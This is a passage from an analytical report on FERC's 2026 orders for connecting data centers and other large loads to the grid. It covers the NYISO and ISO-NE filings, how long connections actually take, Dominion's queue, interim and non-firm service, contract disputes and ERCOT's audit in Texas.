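NYISO told FERC that it needed the 90-day pause partly because of its transmission model, according to FERC's August order granting the request (FERC, 2026). Under FERC's standard tariff, a customer reserves the right to move power across the grid. NYISO instead uses a financial model, in which a supplier schedules power through the market and pays the price difference between two places when the lines connecting them are congested.

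Suppose power costs $40 per megawatt-hour upstate and $70 in New York City. A supplier moving 100 megawatt-hours to the city pays $3,000 to use the congested lines. It can protect itself by buying a contract that pays it the price difference. The contract pays money but doesn't reserve space on the lines, so it is hard to fit into this system a service like PJM's firm contract demand, which guarantees a data center, say, 200 MW.

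In its earlier comments on the Energy Department's proposal for a national process, NYISO (2025) warned FERC about regional differences and asked for room to design its own rules. It also noted that FERC had just rejected a tariff from Tri-State, a power cooperative in the West, because parts of it appeared to intrude on state regulation of retail rates.

#### The November filing

Wilson and Li noted that before the June order, NYISO expected to file its changes for large loads by December 2026 and those for co-location in 2027. The order therefore brought the first filing forward by only a few weeks, but it put pressure on NYISO to deal with co-location much sooner. The state's reliability council, NYSRC (2026), supported the pause and told NYISO in July that the extra time would allow a more comprehensive and better-supported proposal. It limited its comments to keeping the grid reliable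 as large loads arrive.

In slides on the order, NYISO (2026) reminded its members that tariff changes normally go through committee votes on the exact language. It scheduled the votes for October and filed on November 16.

Under the filing, NYISO would automatically reduce power to large loads with non-firm service when the price reached $200 per megawatt-hour, according to Gayed. In effect, NYISO would treat a non-firm data center like a power plant that costs $200 per megawatt-hour to run, cutting its demand before paying another plant more than that. This suits New York's market, where prices already determine who uses a crowded line.

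The drawback for developers is that many would rather pay for power than shut down. At $300 per megawatt-hour, a 300 MW data center would spend $90,000 an hour on electricity, which may be much less than its computing is worth. But if it could always outbid other customers, its demand would raise their prices when power is scarcest, and the utility might need to build infrastructure for it after all.

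Those hours could become more common. Two days after the filing, NYISO said the state would be about 225 MW short of power resources in 2033 and 1,850 MW short by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). A single 300 MW data center missing from the forecast would more than double the 2033 shortage if it took firm service and brought no new supply. A data center on non-firm service would add little to the shortage, as long as prices reach $200 when the state runs short.

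NYISO was also working on longer-term reforms to its planning and markets. In its July generation report, it set a target of around March 2027 for filing them, according to a summary by the law firm Day Pitney (2026). As of early December, there was no public sign that FERC had ruled on the November proposal.

### New England

ISO-NE, New England's grid operator, already had a process for network service requests that suppliers could use to connect new loads to the region's shared high-voltage lines. In comments on the Energy Department's proposal, ISO-NE told FERC that national rules could draw on this process, which the region had recently revised. But the tariff had no special rules for a 300 MW data center.

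ISO-NE had had little reason to adopt specific provisions for large loads. Demand in New England was flat or falling over the past decade, and the region generally had plenty of supply and few crowded lines, according to ISO-NE's July generation report (2026). FERC acknowledged in its order to ISO-NE that developers had proposed fewer data centers there than in other regions. Wilson and Li wrote that FERC's concern was less urgent than in PJM, but that it still found the tariff appeared unlawful without such provisions.

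ISO-NE published its first forecast of large loads on May 1, 2026, according to *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026), an article on its news site, ISO Newswire. ISO-NE surveys transmission owners about possible projects and leaves out those that aren't far enough along. According to its slides on the method, it then counts each remaining project at a reduced size based on how likely the project is and what kind of load it is, so a 200 MW proposal might count as 100 MW. It also estimates how each project's demand will develop over 20 years.

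ISO-NE, the region's transmission owners and the New England Power Pool, the organization of companies that take part in ISO-NE's markets, jointly filed a single package they had agreed on November 13. PJM's transmission owners, by contrast, planned to file their rates and cost recovery agreements separately. The joint filing suggests that ISO-NE had fewer disputes to settle. Few companies had existing data center projects to protect, which would have made it easier to agree on strict rules.

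#### The application and the study

ISO-NE would treat a business or factory as a large load if its site has a gross peak demand of at least 50 MW and connects above 60 kilovolts, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). The voltage limit includes customers on 69-kilovolt lines, whom FERC's suggested definition left out. "Gross" means that on-site generation isn't subtracted from the total. A 300 MW data center with a 280 MW gas plant would still be a large load, even though it would normally draw only 20 MW from the grid.

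An applicant would pay a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 and a study deposit of $150,000. ISO-NE would finish the study in 90 days, the upper end of FERC's range, unless the project needed electromagnetic transient simulations or a joint study with other projects. Many data centers could need the simulations because of their power electronics. SPP's rules have a similar gap, so a developer in either region can plan on 90 days only if the basic study raises no difficult questions.

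#### Firm, interim and non-firm service

ISO-NE would offer firm service, interim service and non-firm contract demand. Firm service could start only after the utility finished all the network upgrades and the customer designated new generating capacity for the load. Interim service would let a data center start earlier and would last seven years or until the upgrades were in service, whichever took longer. If the upgrades took nine years, the data center could keep interim service for all nine, while SPP's conditional service would end after seven.

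ISO-NE could reduce some or all of the demand of customers on interim or non-firm service when their local price rose above $250 per megawatt-hour. Prices in the region are now that high in about 1% of hours, or 88 hours a year. Most data centers could run on backup generators during those hours if the hours came a few at a time.

The 88 hours when prices pass $250 may fall close together, because power prices in New England often jump during long cold spells, when homes and power plants compete for natural gas. If all 88 hours came in one cold spell, the data center would need fuel for almost four days. The 1% figure also describes a grid with few large loads, and new ones would push prices up, so a bank financing a data center would want to know how often prices would pass $250 in 2032.

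On-site generation would lower a data center's bill less in New England than in PJM. ISO-NE would not let large loads subtract their generators' output from their demand, while FERC's ruling for PJM lets a large site subtract the first 50 MW.

#### Who brings the power plants

The strictest part of the proposal requires customers on firm service to bring new capacity. ISO-NE had announced the idea in July. It didn't plan to buy capacity for large loads through the regional market, according to ISO Newswire's *Update on ISO-NE compliance with FERC large and co-located loads order* (2026). ISO-NE would also exclude loads on interim and non-firm service from the amount of capacity the region must buy, so other customers would not have to pay for power plants to serve a data center that had agreed to have its power cut.

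PJM had proposed something similar, and FERC rejected it on October 9, five weeks before ISO-NE filed. PJM would have imposed the cuts on new large loads that brought no capacity, and FERC objected mainly that PJM had intruded on the states' authority. ISO-NE's legal position is somewhat stronger because it attaches the requirement to one type of transmission service, which FERC regulates, and a data center without new capacity can choose another type.

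For the data center, though, the result could be much the same, because if it brings no capacity, it has to accept that the operator may cut its power when supply is tight. States or data center companies could therefore repeat the objections they made to PJM's plan, and ISO-NE would have to explain why a choice of services makes its own rule lawful. ISO-NE also has a weaker practical case, because PJM was already short of capacity, while New England would be trying to prevent a shortage that data centers might cause later.

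Much of that argument will have to wait for the detailed rules on new capacity. ISO-NE expects to file them in 2027 and to continue discussions with the region's companies until then, according to its project page, *Large Loads Integration Key Project*. The rules will have to cover what counts as new, how long the plant must stay committed to the data center, and what happens if the plant opens late. PJM needed elaborate provisions to answer the same questions.

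ISO-NE wants to start taking applications under the new process on June 1, 2027. A developer that applied that day would have its study by the end of August if ISO-NE needed no extra simulations. But the developer couldn't know the full cost of firm service until FERC had approved the capacity rules, so the first applicants may have to begin with interim or non-firm service.

FERC normally has 60 days to act on a filing, so its deadline for the November filing is January 12, 2027, though the June start date could give it more time. As of early December, FERC had not publicly ruled on the proposal, and New England's existing process for network service remained in force.

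## Have connection times shortened?

As of early December 2026, no published figures showed data centers getting power faster than before FERC's June orders. Faster connections this soon would be surprising, because most of the new rules outside SPP were still proposals. A data center that got its first power in fall 2026 had probably applied years before FERC acted.

### What to measure

News reports often confuse the time a study takes with the time a data center waits for power. Bloomberg Government's *US Acts to Speed Up Power Grid Hook-Ups for AI Data Centers* (2026) described FERC's 90-day goal as "a dramatic acceleration of a process that currently can take years." This greatly exaggerates the likely improvement because it compares 90 days for a study alone with years that include construction. Other figures measure only the time until an agreement is signed, which usually happens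 before most of the construction.

Even the date of first power can be misleading, because data centers increase their power use gradually. The local grid plan from Dominion (2025), the main utility in northern Virginia, included a new switching station for a data center that wanted service in July 2027. Dominion expected the site to use 4 MW in its first summer and 136 MW by the summer of 2029. If Dominion supplied the first 4 MW a year early but the other 132 MW late, the connection time would look shorter even though the customer was worse off.

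The most useful record for a developer would give the dates when each project submitted a complete application, received its study report, first received power and received the full amount it requested. It would also show whether the utility can cut that power. No region appears to publish all of this for large loads.

### Waits before the orders

Dominion's waits are the best documented. In August 2024, its transmission business told the utilities it serves that connecting a large data center would take one to three years longer than before, or up to seven years in total, according to Bloomberg (2024). The process had typically taken three to four years, Axios (2024) reported. A Dominion executive said the longer wait had already been the "reality for some time."

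This was Dominion's estimate for new requests above 100 MW, not for projects it had already evaluated. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, so its waits are a poor guide to those in places with fewer requests and more spare capacity on their power lines. *Large Load Reform*, a Washington think tank analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, also puts the longest waits at seven years "in some regions" but does not name them.

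Developers typically ask for power within two years, according to Fortune (2026), and equipment makers told FERC that a data center may take only one to two years to build. Even the three-to-four-year wait that used to be normal in Virginia could therefore leave a finished data center without full power for a year or more. IFP, a policy research group, told FERC in *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026) that some AI data centers face years of delay even where power is available.

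Most utilities publish the size of their queue instead of how long customers wait. The Texas utility Oncor had more than 180,000 MW of large loads in its queue in May 2026, and Georgia Power had commitments for more than 15,000 MW in April, according to Kahrl and Frick. These totals can grow because more customers apply, the utility works slowly, or one developer files the same project in several places.

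### The claim of a ten-year wait

The trade press reports much longer waits. MarketScale, a business news site, cites Forbes for waits of up to 14 years in northern Virginia. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* says some waits in PJM have passed eight years. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, gives seven years as the average for a 100 MW connection, although Dominion had given seven years as the maximum.

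These figures are all hard to trace to data centers that waited that long. The eight-year figure may be for power plants, since Data Center Frontier describes large loads entering a queue "already congested with generation." In PJM, most data centers go through the local utility's process instead of that queue.

A developer at the back of the line could still wait ten years. In February 2026, Dominion told Virginia's regulator that it had about 70,000 MW of large connection requests, according to Virginia Business. It expected to connect about 25,000 MW by the end of 2031, and the other 45,000 MW had no connection date. News From The States reported that Dominion takes up about ten of the largest requests at a time and caps each project at 300 MW.

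At that rate, each batch covers at most 3,000 MW, so 45,000 MW would fill 15 batches. If Dominion had studied none of those projects, each batch took six months, and nobody dropped out, the last developer would get its results after seven and a half years. Construction would bring the total wait to about a decade. But many of those projects will probably drop out, which would shorten the wait for the rest. The evidence therefore supports a wait of four to seven years for large new requests in Dominion's territory. Ten years or more is a projection for the last in line, and there is little sign that it has been typical anywhere.

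### Figures since June

Only a few new figures have come out since the orders, and none measures the full wait from request to connection. SPP's August count for Missouri shows how many requests had reached each stage, but not how long each request took. Dominion reported at the end of July that its contracted data center load had grown by more than 5,000 MW, or 11%, since December (Oladimeji, 2026, *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity*). It had grown by only about 1,000 MW in the last three months of 2025.

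The pace of signing contracts seems to have increased, but the figures don't show how long the customers had waited or when they will get power. If the new figure runs through the end of June, nearly all of the growth came before FERC acted.

Outside observers were cautious. Majkut and colleagues expected the orders to lead to "multiyear, piecemeal modernization." On November 30, two weeks after most of the regional filings, *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reported that developers faced a more fractured landscape than ever. Operators' study figures won't include the time companies spend learning each region's rules.

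Nobody can yet credit the orders with a change in connection times. SPP's study rules and conditional service came before the orders, so any improvement there would be mostly due to those earlier changes. In the other regions, the first studies under new rules could finish in 2027 if FERC approves the filings. At Dominion's old pace of three to four years, a data center that applied in early 2027 would get power in 2030 or 2031.

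By then it will be hard to separate FERC's effect on wait times from other influences. Utility Dive (2026) reported in August that at least 81 cities and counties had moratoria on data center development. The same month, Pennsylvania's governor offered faster permits to data centers that bring new power supplies and meet other conditions. Projected electricity demand also far exceeded what the supply of computer chips would support. If chip shortages or local moratoria lead fewer data centers to apply, queues will shorten whether or not FERC's rules work.

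The average wait can also fall without any project connecting sooner. Suppose five serious projects each wait four years and five doubtful ones each wait seven, for an average of five and a half. If higher deposits drive away the doubtful projects, the average falls to four years, even if the serious projects wait as long as before. To judge the new rules, analysts would have to compare similar projects that applied before and after the change.

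### What the generator reforms suggest

FERC's 2023 rule overhauling the generator queue is the nearest precedent. On June 23, 2026, five days after the show cause orders, the clean energy trade group Advanced Energy United published a review of how grid operators were carrying out the rule. Nearly three years after FERC issued the rule, the review found significant progress but no evidence yet that operators were processing requests more quickly, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*. The group's members want faster connections, so it has some reason to stress what remains undone.

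This is partly because the usual statistic responds slowly. Power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to operating commercially, according to Berkeley Lab research that Fortune cited. A typical one applied around 2020, well before the reform. Projects that apply under the new rules will take years to affect the median, and data center figures will lag in the same way. Study times should change first, so they are the better early test of whether the new rules are working.

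Generator queues are only a partial guide to how long data centers will wait, because the grid operator runs the generator process, while a data center usually depends on its local utility. Many generator developers also drop out. Quartz (2026), citing Berkeley Lab, reported that only 13% of the capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2019 had reached commercial operation, and that more than 2,060,000 MW was waiting at the end of 2025. Data center developers also file speculative requests, but nobody has tracked those long enough to calculate a similar completion rate.

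FERC's experience with generators suggests that reform for large loads could be slow. Julia Matevosyan, who co-wrote the June report on large-load connections by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an engineers' association, said generator connections were also "fragmented and inconsistent" before FERC standardized them, and that the process took time. ESIG recommended a similar FERC procedure for loads and a move toward studying requests in groups as their number grows.

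### A timeline for one data center

A project in Dominion (2026), the utility's latest local plan, shows what takes time in connecting a data center. A data center of more than 100 MW in Stafford County, Virginia, needs a new 230-kilovolt substation called Alto.

| Date | Step | Time since the first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Dominion presents the need for the substation | Start |
| October 2025 | Dominion presents its solution | 22 months |
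| July 2027 | Requested start of service, with 26 MW of summer demand | 43 months |
| Summer 2029 | Forecast demand of 214 MW | About 5½ years |

The 43 months fall within the three to four years that Dominion once considered typical, but the customer must have applied before the first meeting, and Dominion could miss the requested date of July 2027.

A 90-day study could have saved this project between zero and about 19 months. The higher figure assumes that Dominion spent the whole 22 months on studies and could have started building as soon as they ended. But the request was for service in July 2027. If the developer chose that date to suit its own construction, a faster study would have given it more certainty but would not have opened the project earlier.

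#### When the data center also needs a new line

In a harder case, a hypothetical 300 MW data center needs both a substation and a new transmission line, and would wait the full seven years. If the studies take one year, the line takes the remaining six. The substation, also built after the studies, takes 21 months, the time between Dominion's solution and the requested service date at Alto.

The table shows months from the application. It assumes that the data center is ready when the substation is, and that existing lines have some spare capacity for interim service until the new line opens.

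| Case | Study finished | First power | Full firm service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year study | Month 12 | Month 84 | Month 84 |
| 90-day study | Month 3 | Month 75 | Month 75 |
| One-year study and interim service | Month 12 | Month 33 | Month 84 |
| 90-day study and interim service | Month 3 | Month 24 | Month 75 |

The faster study saves nine months, or about 11% of the wait. Interim service delivers the first power 51 months sooner, even with the slower study. PJM's proposed one-year joint study would save no time in this example, but PJM's interim service could save years.

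Avoiding the need for a new line could also save more time than a faster study. If dynamic line ratings or advanced conductors could do the same job here in the one to three years that industry groups claim, full firm service would come between month 24, when the substation is ready, and month 39, rather than in month 75 with a conventional line. A place with no suitable line nearby still needs a new one.

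Competitive bidding for a large regional line could also add more time than the faster study saves. The transmission company American Transmission estimates the delay at 18 to 24 months, according to ENR. The utilities that complained to FERC in April gave the same estimate.

#### Transformers and power plants

The faster study helps only if the utility would otherwise have waited for the results before ordering equipment. If the substation's transformer takes 30 months to arrive and the utility orders it when a 90-day study ends, interim power would start in month 33 instead of month 24. That delay would cancel the nine months the study had saved.

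A deadline for finishing a study doesn't speed up transformer deliveries, but a utility could avoid the wait by keeping transformers in stock or ordering them before it knows which customer will need them. Kahrl and Frick list 41 possible ways to speed up connections, including buying equipment in advance and letting large customers build some of the grid equipment themselves. If no data center ends up using a transformer ordered in advance, other customers may have to pay for it.

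Power plants can take even longer. Suppose the data center needs only the substation, but its region is short of generation and the utility plans a new plant to serve it. If the utility requests the plant's connection the day the data center applies, and the plant takes the median five years, it will open around month 60. The data center would have to wait until then for firm service, whether its own study took three months or twelve. It could start in month 24 only if it accepted cuts to its power when the region ran short.

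### Whether interim service will work as planned

Power plants' experience with connections that work only when the grid has room is not encouraging. Since 2010, operators outside Texas have not processed requests for these connections significantly faster than requests for full service, according to an analysis reported by pv magazine (2026). The analysis measured the time from request to agreement.

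Tyler Norris and Dalia Patino-Echeverri, both then at Duke University, offered an explanation in 2024. Outside Texas, engineers studied both kinds of request in similar ways, and the upgrade costs were often comparable. Interim service for data centers could save little time for the same reason. If engineers assume a data center willing to accept power cuts will still draw full power when the grid is most strained, they will ask for nearly the same upgrades as before. To save time, the utility has to trust the controls enough to connect the customer before finishing those upgrades.

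Some evidence suggests that data centers can reduce demand reliably. Utility Dive reported that in a British test, software from the company Emerald AI cut an AI computing load by more than a third in under a minute while protecting critical work. In an Oregon data center, the same company's software reduced power use by 20% in simulated weather emergencies. Both demonstrations were arranged in advance, and a utility needs to know whether a data center will reduce demand on a hot afternoon when its owner has paying customers waiting.

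Control is therefore an obstacle to agreement. Silicon Valley Power, a city utility in California, told Utility Dive that a data center seeking a faster connection must let the utility operate the breaker that cuts it off, and called this "non-negotiable." The Electric Power Research Institute, which runs several of the pilots, warned that data centers find this hard to accept because a sudden loss of power could damage expensive hardware. A negotiated schedule for reducing power gradually, with the breaker as a last resort, would partly address both concerns.

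Some developers already seem willing to compromise. An executive at Terawulf, which is building a 750 MW AI data center, told Utility Dive that anyone who wants grid power at scale today "cannot have 100% of the hours." *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* (Savalia, 2026), written by an electrical engineer, argues that customers who arrive ready to cut their demand will get power faster. The timeline above supports that view, at least where existing lines have spare capacity.

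In their June report, Kahrl and Frick thought regulators could streamline connection procedures within one to two years but would need longer to introduce non-firm service. If they are right, the rules that save the most time may come last, although SPP's conditional service is an exception.

### Screening requests and adding duties

FERC also hopes to save time by discouraging speculative requests. In the example of Dominion's 45,000 MW, removing half of the projects would cut the last developer's wait for a study from seven and a half years to about four. In a crowded queue, that would matter far more than finishing each study a few months sooner, and it would free engineers to work on projects that are likely to open.

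Fewer speculative projects should also mean fewer repeated studies. UT Austin's *UT Symposium on Large Loads Report, Phase 3* says repeated studies in Texas make it hard to predict when a large load will get power, especially when nobody has decided which results are final.

However, the extra tests and comparisons FERC wants in each study give engineers more work. Utilities will also have to check ride-through settings, install monitoring equipment and negotiate minimum payments. Some of this work may prevent accidents that would delay later projects, but it won't shorten the first study.

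The net effect on connection times probably depends on how many of the requests in a utility's queue are doubtful. Strict deposits could save years at a utility with hundreds of doubtful requests, but a utility with five serious customers would gain little from screening and would still have to run the extra tests. The generator reforms involved a similar tradeoff, which is a reason not to count on quick results.

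### Disputes over contracts

The parties can disagree about money even after a study is finished. In August, Utility Dive reported on two such cases before FERC, in Wisconsin and Illinois.

The Wisconsin case concerns contracts for serving a Microsoft data center campus. American Transmission, which owns the lines, negotiated them with Wisconsin Electric Power, an affiliated utility. Microsoft told FERC that it had no say in the terms and that they contained errors and contradictions. It objected that large customers could pay twice for the same equipment, that a fee for leaving early would be a windfall for American Transmission, and that American Transmission hadn't justified collecting money for projects still under construction. It also said the minimum-charge contract wouldn't protect the utility's other retail customers from having to pay for the facilities.

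American Transmission and the utility replied that the contracts protect other customers and respond directly to FERC's June orders. Wisconsin's utility commission called the contracts better than past practice but "far from fully responsive" to what FERC had asked of MISO. Microsoft wanted FERC to appoint a settlement judge to help the parties negotiate, and argued that its input was necessary for a timely connection.

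The orders could delay Microsoft's campus before they speed up other projects. FERC left open the amounts and methods for guaranteed payments, and the companies involved now disagree about them. Microsoft may have to wait for the details to be settled or go ahead under terms it dislikes. If FERC approves a standard contract for MISO, later customers will have less to argue about.

In Illinois, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused the utility ComEd of using its monopoly power to block a planned data center. The dispute, which also led to a lawsuit, is mainly about when the developer had to post a security deposit. ComEd asked FERC to cancel the contract that secured the project's transmission costs, and canceled a retail service agreement that was awaiting state approval, according to PowerHouse Hillwood.

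The company told FERC that ComEd and its sister utilities use contracts whose terms vary by customer, and that the rules that protect generators from anticompetitive behavior don't cover large loads. ComEd has an interest in enforcing deposit deadlines, since they protect other customers from developers who can't pay. A standard contract would also protect those customers, and would make it easier to tell whether the utility was treating one developer more harshly than another.

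Neither case gives a figure for the delay. A project that loses its contract may also be missing from the statistics, because a data center that never opens has no connection time to average.

### Texas

Texas has some advantages over the regions FERC regulates. Nearly all of ERCOT's grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction, so a single state commission can approve rules for both the grid operator and the utilities. Generators have also reached agreements faster there than elsewhere. ERCOT was preparing to study about 300 data centers, each 75 MW or larger, as a group in a first round called Batch Zero.

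Governor Greg Abbott then paused new data center connections and ordered an audit of the proposals. By August, ERCOT's queue had grown to about 474,000 MW, more than five times its record peak demand, and data centers accounted for roughly 90% of it. ERCOT planned to file the audit results on December 10, according to Utility Dive. ERCOT had been due to finish the Batch Zero study by April 9, 2027, but told regulators it would miss that date and did not yet have a new one.

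The audit may remove many speculative requests, which would help the developers who remain, but it has delayed projects that had almost finished the process. In August, 17 large loads, mostly data centers, had passed ERCOT's stability assessment and planned to start drawing power later in the year. Together they would eventually use about 6,600 MW. All of them still had to go through the audit before they could get ERCOT's approval to switch on.
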